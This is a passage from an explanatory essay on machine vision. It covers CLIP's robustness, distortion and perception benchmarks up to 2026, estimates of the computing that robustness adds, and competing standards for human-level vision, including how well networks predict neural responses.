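The group also fitted a statistical model to all 52 networks and found a strong effect of large training sets (p = 5 × 10⁻⁹). Using a transformer had no significant effect on its own, though the effect of data depended on the type of network. The statistical model had no term for computing, so the comparisons between networks of the same design are better evidence about the effect of computing.

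### Why CLIP carried over to other photographs

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures from the web with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match. Classifiers trained on ImageNet typically lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the careful recreation of the test set, while CLIP lost about 6.

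Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to find the cause. They used a measure called effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that a more accurate network usually does better on both sets:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the original score

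The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to ImageNet-trained networks. By the line Recht and colleagues fitted, a network with 76% accuracy on the original pictures should score about 64% on the new ones. If it scores 70%, as it would with CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy, its effective robustness is 6 points.

The first experiment tested whether training on captions explained the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Fang's team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 to match these pictures with their text and another to predict the usual labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's. Starting the text-matching model from CLIP's trained language component raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

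For the second experiment, the team removed almost all the language. They took a vision transformer that had learned from 15 million varied Flickr photographs without using the captions. They then trained it to classify 1.7 million of those photographs, using a label only where a caption contained the name of exactly one category. CLIP training on the same 15 million photographs gave a network of the same size a slightly higher score:

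| Training on 15 million Flickr pictures | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Pictures first, then simple labels | 35.7 | 18.8 |

Both were more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of similar accuracy. The variety of the photographs is the best explanation, since the two networks have the same design and need the same computing per picture. The number of photographs alone is a worse explanation, because earlier work found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues also cite a finding by CLIP's designers that network size did not affect effective robustness.

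Larger networks can still be worth the extra computing. Effective robustness measures how well accuracy carries over to new pictures, so a small network with good effective robustness can still make many mistakes. The two networks trained on Flickr pictures correctly classified less than 40% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, far fewer than CLIP did. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question which of CLIP's features made it robust.

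A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the distortion tests, although the transformer version did nearly as well as people. Geirhos and colleagues found that neither the transformer nor CLIP's training method explained the transformer version's result by itself, but that the two worked well together. They also trained a new ResNet-50 on CLIP's labels for all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, which did not make it more robust. Data may therefore be enough for a model to handle ordinary photographs from new sources, while resistance to distortions depends partly on the model's design.

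Carlsmith reports that by 2020 BiT-L had raised the best top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects in unusual positions, by 25%, to 80%. That is still below the roughly 95% that people scored in a small preliminary test, even though BiT-L had five guesses per picture. BiT-L has the same design as the largest BiT-M network but was trained on more pictures. It needs about 180 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, but the result doesn't show that robustness required all of it, because BiT-L also had more training data.

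### Had the models already seen the distortions?

Picture collections from the web include blurry, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. A network trained on them may do well on a blur test because its training data included blurry pictures, much as the Tübingen group trained ResNet-50s on particular distortions in 2018. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few with stranger distortions such as eidolons.

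Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear even in collections of billions of web pictures. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs with similar colours, and another redraws it as bent vertical lines. The other four cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken alternate squares.

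The team tested 58 models and 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and then two seconds to choose among 16 categories. The best model far outperformed the best person on stickers, shapes and the brightness pattern. They performed about equally on the other three distortions, and people beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines.

This is good evidence that some models can handle distortions they were not trained on. The comparison slightly favours the models, because it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people for each distortion. However, the best person is a high standard, and Li and colleagues do not say how large a network must be to match an average person.

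One of the larger models, the vision transformer ViT-H, averaged 57% on the six distortions, compared with 99.8% on clean pictures. It had trained on two billion web pictures and then on ImageNet. After further training on ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, its average rose to 88%, with no change in computing per picture. This shows that the network was large enough for these distortions and had lacked suitable training, though it doesn't show general robustness.

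At 336 by 336 pixels, ViT-H needs about 7.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per picture, 100 times as much as ResNet-50. A much larger network appeared in 2023, when Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, described ViT-22B. The largest comparable vision transformer before it had 4 billion weights. With 256 patches per picture, ViT-22B needs about

22 × 10⁹ × 256 × 2 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP

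ViT-22B uses roughly 1,500 times as much computing as ResNet-50. But ViT-L had already passed the human average on the 2021 distortion tests with about a ninetieth of ViT-22B's computing, so ViT-22B's size is a poor guide to how much computing robustness requires.

### Making the same mistakes as people

A model can match human accuracy and still fail on different pictures. The Tübingen group measured this with error consistency:

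κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means the person and the model are both right or both wrong about a picture. If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on about 90.5% of pictures by chance, so high agreement alone means little. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

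CLIP had the highest consistency with people, at 0.28, compared with 0.21 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, scored 0.17. On sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred pictures and the shape-against-texture images, more accurate models made mistakes that were more like people's. On the other twelve sets they did not, even though they were more accurate than people.

Li and colleagues found the same thing with their new distortions, where κ ranged from about 0 to 0.4. They suspect the models use cues people ignore, including the background. Later models therefore became robust without seeing as people do, and the computing they use shows how much one way of recognising distorted objects requires.

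### Adversarial examples

None of these results shows that a model resists adversarial examples. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the computer alters each batch of training pictures to make the current network mislabel them, then trains the network to give the correct labels anyway. Training takes more computing because altering the pictures requires extra forward and backward passes, but the finished network needs no more computing per picture than it would with ordinary training.

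Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. The setting ε is the size of the changes that the network was trained to resist, and 0 means it had none of this training.

| Setting ε | Accuracy on distorted pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 54.7 |
| 3 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 50.1 |

Strong adversarial training made the networks worse at handling ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees, which people cope with fairly well, caused a 50% drop in accuracy. But networks with more adversarial training relied more on shape, as people do.

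So the two kinds of robustness can conflict, and a single factor for the extra computing that "robustness" requires would be misleading. A network with both kinds might have to be much larger. These experiments don't show how much larger, because all five networks were the same size.

### Simple perception tests in 2026

Recent work has mostly moved from classifiers to multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. The distortions in the LAION-C study were difficult for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two multimodal models tested, but both date from 2024 and current models are much stronger.

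Several newer tests cover things that people see without effort. One is BLINK, a set of 14 tasks described in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026). In one task, the model has to decide which of two marked points is farther from the camera. In another, it has to find the same physical point in two photographs taken from different positions. A model can't do these tasks from captions instead of the pictures.

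*The Cost of Language* (April 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 32.6% at matching points between views and 55.3% at jigsaw puzzles. The model was already old by then, so its scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in November on 2,876 questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. The questions involved counting objects, following lines, reading distorted text and judging which way something is facing. A model got credit for a question if any of three attempts was right.

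| Model | All questions (%) | Counting (%) | Line tracing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 65.6 | 27.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 63.9 | 22.9 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 37.2 | 10.7 | 28.0 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the eight models tested, none of which were from Anthropic or Google. Its mistakes were often strange by human standards. It read the nonsense word "cirto" in a comic-style speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts. When shown a panda hidden in a zigzag pattern, it answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once.

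The gap is larger than it would be on everyday pictures, because the team removed questions that were easy for the models. People also score 100% because the team kept only questions that all three of its human testers, who could zoom in, had answered correctly. Even so, the benchmark shows that the best models of late 2026 failed many visual tasks that ordinary people can do, especially counting.

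Other tests from the same month had more mixed results. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tested open models on the appearance of materials. People were significantly better than the models at matching materials when the lighting or the object's shape changed. Without a reference object, the larger models mostly did as well as people or better.

Fine detail is less of a problem for vision models than it used to be. *Teach with Blinks* (2026) collects results on V\*, which tests whether a model can find small details in a large picture. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 89.0%. DeepEyes, which has only 7 billion weights, scored 82.6% by zooming in on parts of the picture, while OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4 scored 77.0%. Extra computing at run time may therefore help with small details, but the comparison has no score for DeepEyes without zooming and none for people.

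Multimodal models need far more computing than classifiers. The best open model in AppCon-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights. If it uses all of them for each piece of input and divides a picture into 1,000 pieces, it needs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP to process one picture, 7,000 times as much as ResNet-50. Much of the model's capacity serves language and general knowledge, so this figure is a poor estimate of the computing needed for vision alone.

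### How much robustness added to the cost

The 2021 distortion tests included networks of known size as well as people, so they allow a rough estimate of the extra computing. The estimate depends on which earlier network is the starting point.

| Result on distorted pictures | Network | Compared with ResNet-50 | Compared with ResNet-152 | Compared with EfficientNet-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the human average | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 1.1 times | 0.4 times | 4 times |
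| Above it | ViT-L, 14 million pictures | 16 times | 5 times | 60 times |
| Far above it | Noisy Student | 45 times | 15 times | 170 times |

Matching people on these tests therefore took **between 1 and 16 times the computing of ResNet-50**. It took 4 to 60 times the computing of EfficientNet-B2, a range mostly between Carlsmith's low guess of 10 and his middle guess of 100. At ten pictures a second, CLIP needs 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and ViT-L needs 1.2 × 10¹², so both are still near or within the range of the visual-system estimates.

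The upper end of 16 is fairly firm for this kind of test, because ViT-L beat the human average with that much computing. The lower end comes from one network that came close to the performance of people who had only a fifth of a second to look. The true minimum could be lower, since the designers of these models wanted accuracy and did not look for the smallest network that would perform as well.

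For objects in unusual positions, BiT-L used about 47 times as much computing as ResNet-50 and still appeared to fall short of people, so the factor needed to match them could be higher. This evidence doesn't establish a factor for adversarial examples, or for counting and the other perception tasks that the models of 2026 still fail.

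## What would a machine have to do to count as having human-level vision?

Researchers have used at least four standards for human-level vision. A machine might have to match people's scores on a fixed test, recognise objects at a glance, still recognise them in unfamiliar kinds of picture, or do everything that people do with their eyes. By the end of 2015, ResNet had beaten one trained person on a fixed test. That year's networks only partly succeeded at recognising objects at a glance, and they did badly on unfamiliar kinds of picture. They could not do most of the other things people use vision for, because their designers had built them only to label photographs.

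### Matching people on a fixed test

Many researchers treat a benchmark score as enough to show human-level vision. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, remark in passing that networks have reached human level at classifying objects. Carlsmith quotes a 2017 review led by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The review cites AlexNet as evidence that machines match people on "challenging object recognition tasks", although AlexNet's error was about three times Karpathy's.

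Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that deep neural networks are poor models of how people see. But they agree that contest entries had matched or passed people on ImageNet by 2017, when 29 of the 38 teams were more than 95% accurate.

In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) compared this kind of standard to Alan Turing's test of intelligence. A machine passes if it performs as well as people do, however it works inside. Some months before AlexNet's success, they warned that such a standard depends on the choice of pictures, tasks and measures. ImageNet results support this, because ResNet beat Karpathy when each had five guesses, but classifiers of early 2015 were well behind trained people when only one guess counted.

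### Recognising objects at a glance

DiCarlo and colleagues study one part of vision, which they call core object recognition. This is the ability to tell an object apart from all other possible objects after seeing it for less than 200 milliseconds, with no hint about what the object will be or where it will appear. The viewer must do this despite changes in the object's position, size, pose and background.

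The time limit comes from experiments. Monkeys respond to a picture in about 250 milliseconds and people in about 350, including the time taken to make the response. Both can also recognise pictures shown one after another for less than 100 milliseconds each, so ten pictures a second is a good rate for this standard.

DiCarlo and colleagues regard the changes in appearance as the central difficulty. If a cup always produced the same pattern on the retina, a machine could simply look the pattern up. To show what the brain has to do instead, they treat the responses of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a car turns or moves away, its point traces out a surface. In the retina, the surfaces for different objects are tangled together like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. By the time the signal reaches the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage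 of the brain's recognition pathway, a simple rule can separate them:

w · r > threshold

Here r is the list of neurons' responses and w is a list of weights. A classifier's last layer computes the same kind of weighted sum for each label, so its earlier layers have to do the untangling.

The networks of 2014 and 2015 met part of this standard. In the Tübingen experiments, where people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, the networks did better than people on ordinary photographs but worse on rotated ones. The networks also did badly on ObjectNet, which varies pose and background, two of the changes that DiCarlo and colleagues list. People did better on ObjectNet, but they had unlimited time, so the comparison doesn't measure recognition at a glance.

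"All other possible objects" also covers far more than ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Carlsmith cites estimates that people know about 5,000 faces and up to 30,000 kinds of object. People also recognise individual objects, such as a particular mug.

A machine that met this standard would still not recognise everything people can. *Beyond core object recognition*, a study of partly hidden objects, treats recognising hidden, incomplete and crowded objects as outside the core ability. Researchers think recognising them requires recurrent processing, in which signals also travel sideways or back to earlier stages. AlexNet, VGG and ResNet only pass signals forward.

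### Coping with unfamiliar pictures

Researchers who tested classifiers on pictures with fog, noise and odd camera angles applied a stricter standard. They expected a machine with human-level vision to stay accurate when pictures changed in ways that people cope with. The networks of 2015 failed these tests. By 2021 the best models had passed the Tübingen tests of distorted pictures, at least when compared with people who saw each picture briefly, so by this standard the milestone came several years later.

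Carlsmith explicitly judges human-level performance by how well a machine does the task, so the machine doesn't have to fail on the same pictures as people. This standard is hard to test in practice because the supply of unfamiliar pictures is endless. A model can pass every existing test and fail the next one, so a claim to have met the standard has to specify which changes in the pictures it covers.

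### Doing everything people do with their eyes

The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object in a picture is "a tiny portion" of what the visual system can do. She described the core of vision as understanding the world as a three-dimensional space one can move through. DiCarlo and colleagues list tracking objects, avoiding obstacles and grasping among the tasks their definition leaves out. Vision also fills in what the eye doesn't receive, which an ordinary image classifier doesn't do. When people see a grating that seems to rotate between two positions, activity in V1 represents the positions in between, where the grating never appeared.

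Moravec was working towards this broad kind of vision. He built robots that had to move around, and his 1998 scale of visual tasks doesn't include naming photographs. In 2000 he called people "veteran overachievers at perception and navigation", because their ancestors had competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger. In 1980 his Stanford vehicle took five hours to cover 30 metres.

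The program he was developing in 2000 combined views from several cameras into a three-dimensional map of a room, accurate to about a centimetre. Other programs would then find clear paths, floors, walls and doors in the map. He judged success by whether the robot could do a job. Customers wanted robots to go six months between serious mistakes, and they rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs.

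Moravec's plan for robots puts simple chores before naming objects. He expected the first general-purpose robots to do such chores at 5,000 MIPS. Only the third generation, at 5 million MIPS, would have a detailed model of the world that included "a thing's name, value, proper location and purpose". His idea of vision did include recognition, since he mentioned programs that read text and analysed faces, but only as one ability among several. His hardware estimates cover all these abilities because they scale up from the retina to whole brains, with no separate estimate for the tissue that recognises objects.

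The classifiers of 2015, which only labelled still pictures, therefore can't show that Moravec's idea of human-level vision had arrived.

### Was recognition the hard part?

There is still a reasonable case for treating 2015 as the milestone. DiCarlo and colleagues identified recognition despite changes in appearance as the main obstacle for computer vision, and machines improved greatly at it between 2012 and 2015. If the hardest part of a problem is solved, the rest may follow fairly quickly. According to Cadena and colleagues, networks trained to classify objects also learn features useful for many other visual tasks.

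The importance of recognition is harder to judge from the brain. DiCarlo and colleagues point out that about half of a monkey's neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, deals with vision, and take this as a sign of how much computation recognition requires. But the same half also processes motion and depth and helps guide action, so the figure equally supports the broad standard, which includes those abilities.

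A more specific argument is that networks trained to recognise objects come to resemble the visual cortex. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces their layered design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who proposed that brain cells with complex responses combine signals from cells with simpler ones. The design was therefore partly borrowed from the brain, but the weights were learned from pictures, not recordings of neurons.

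Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared artificial neural networks with the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. They recorded from 168 sites in IT while showing the monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects from eight categories, such as cars, faces and fruit. The objects varied in size, position and pose, and the backgrounds gave no clue to the category. The team then tested thousands of small networks on the same pictures. Networks that categorized the objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation between the two was 0.55 for randomly chosen designs and 0.78 for designs selected for accuracy.

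A larger network, HMO, matched human accuracy on the eight-category task. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, about twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance is the variation in a neuron's response that depends on the picture, excluding random differences between repeated showings. Category labels alone don't account for HMO's result, because a hypothetical model with every correct label predicted the neurons' responses less well.

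The HMO network reached human level in May 2014, nine months before the Microsoft result, but only by a very limited version of the glance standard. It chose among eight categories, which is much easier than telling an object from all others, and it was not one of the ImageNet contest winners.

Cadena and colleagues ran a similar test in V1 with VGG-19 itself. Two monkeys saw natural pictures and artificial textures for 60 milliseconds each, and the analysis covered 166 neurons. For each neuron, the team fitted a set of weights to the outputs of one VGG-19 layer:

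predicted firing rate = exp(w · Φ(x) + b)

Φ(x) is the layer's output for picture x, w is the set of weights for that neuron, and b is a constant. The team then tested the predictions on pictures it had not used for fitting.

| Model of V1 | Explainable variance predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| One filter followed by a simple function | 16.3 |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31 |
| Bank of standard edge filters | 45.6 |
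| Three-layer network trained on the neurons | 49.8 |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6 |

The fifth of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers did best, and the layers after it did steadily worse. This makes sense for V1, which is an early stage of the visual system. But the fifth layer beat a bank of edge filters, which contains no information about objects, by only six percentage points. The fitting mattered more. The team fitted about 25,600 weights for each neuron, and when they removed the restrictions that kept most of those weights near zero, the same network's score fell from 52% to 33%.

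Running VGG-19 up to its fifth layer takes about 5.6 billion multiply-adds per picture, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. This is within the retina-based estimates for V1, which range from 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. The agreement is weak evidence because the layer misses nearly half of the explainable variance and the picture covers only a small part of the visual field.

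### Does predicting neurons mean working like the brain?

Bowers and colleagues object that one system can predict another without working in the same way. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin: a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though the two have different mechanisms. They argue that showing two systems share a mechanism takes controlled experiments that change one feature of a picture at a time, such as shape or texture.

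Bowers's team describes an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues that shows how misleading a high score can be. The experimenters added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a patch's position gave away the category, and trained a network that relied on the patches. They then compared the network with monkey IT using a common method that measures how differently each system responds to every pair of pictures and correlates the two sets of differences. For some arrangements of the patches, the network scored as high as networks trained on ImageNet and on the photographs without patches.

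The experimenters had arranged those patches to mirror the pattern of differences in IT, so the result shows only that we can't tell from the score alone whether an ordinary network got it in this way.

The evidence for resemblance is also weaker than it appears. Bowers and colleagues examine Brain-Score, a public ranking of more than 200 networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. At the time, its IT score came from five studies of just three monkeys. Its two tests for V1 agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.42, and one network ranked in the top 10 on one test but outside the top 110 on the other.

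In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that very different networks predicted human inferior temporal (IT) cortex about equally well after training and fitting. Networks trained on objects explained 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124%. If many designs predict IT equally well, a good prediction can't show which design the brain resembles, or how much computing the brain does.

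The replies to Bowers and colleagues mostly defend the networks' promise. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, concede that current networks fail many psychological tests, including tests of overall shape and of how people group parts into wholes. But they note that later networks often overcome such limitations. For example, networks used to rely on texture, and some now rely on shape about as much as people do. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) value the networks as a general framework that researchers can extend, rather than as a finished account of vision.

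Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that the difference between human and machine strategies is growing as networks become larger and more accurate, and they recommend changing how researchers train them. This undermines a natural reading of the 2014 results, that better recognition automatically makes a network more like the brain.

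Bowers and colleagues make a strong case about explaining human vision, but it matters less for deciding whether a machine has human-level vision, because a machine could see as well as people do by entirely different means. Their objection matters more when someone estimates the brain's computing from the number of operations a network performs, since that person is assuming that the network and the brain work in somewhat similar ways.

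### What newer comparisons suggest about the cortex

Bowers and colleagues also question whether evolution shaped the visual system to classify objects at all. Recent comparisons suggest the answer differs between regions. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different visual tasks and, as its title indicates, found that V4, a region between V1 and IT, leans towards tasks that concern what things are. This supports describing V4's work as recognition, though it doesn't support describing the whole visual cortex that way.

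Models trained to predict may describe other regions better. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* presents a network that learns to predict upcoming visual input from recent input. It developed responses like those in several visual areas, including sensitivity to the overall direction of movement, which classifying still pictures does not require. It also matched recordings from the mouse visual cortex more closely than the other models compared. Results from mice are weak evidence about human vision, but this one favours the broad standard, in which seeing includes anticipating what comes next.

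For large parts of the cortex, researchers still don't know what the neurons respond to. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a circular problem in which experimenters have to show the right pictures to learn what a region encodes, but can't find those pictures without already knowing what it encodes.

### Has the bar moved?

A common complaint is that critics of AI set a harder test each time a machine passes one. The complaint has some force against the tests of unfamiliar pictures. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the benchmark of fog, blur and noise all appeared in 2019, four years after the success they called into question. When later models began to beat people on older distortions, LAION-C introduced new ones. There was a good reason for this, but a model's developers could fairly ask when the testing would stop. They could also object to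 HumanSightBench, the 2026 test of counting and line tracing, because it removed questions that models answered easily.

The complaint is much weaker against the other standards. Moravec described vision for mobile robots long before any classifier did well on ImageNet, and DiCarlo and colleagues published their definition of recognition at a glance before AlexNet. The Microsoft team itself warned at the time against reading its result more broadly. Someone who denies that human-level vision arrived in 2015 can therefore rely on standards that were already in print.
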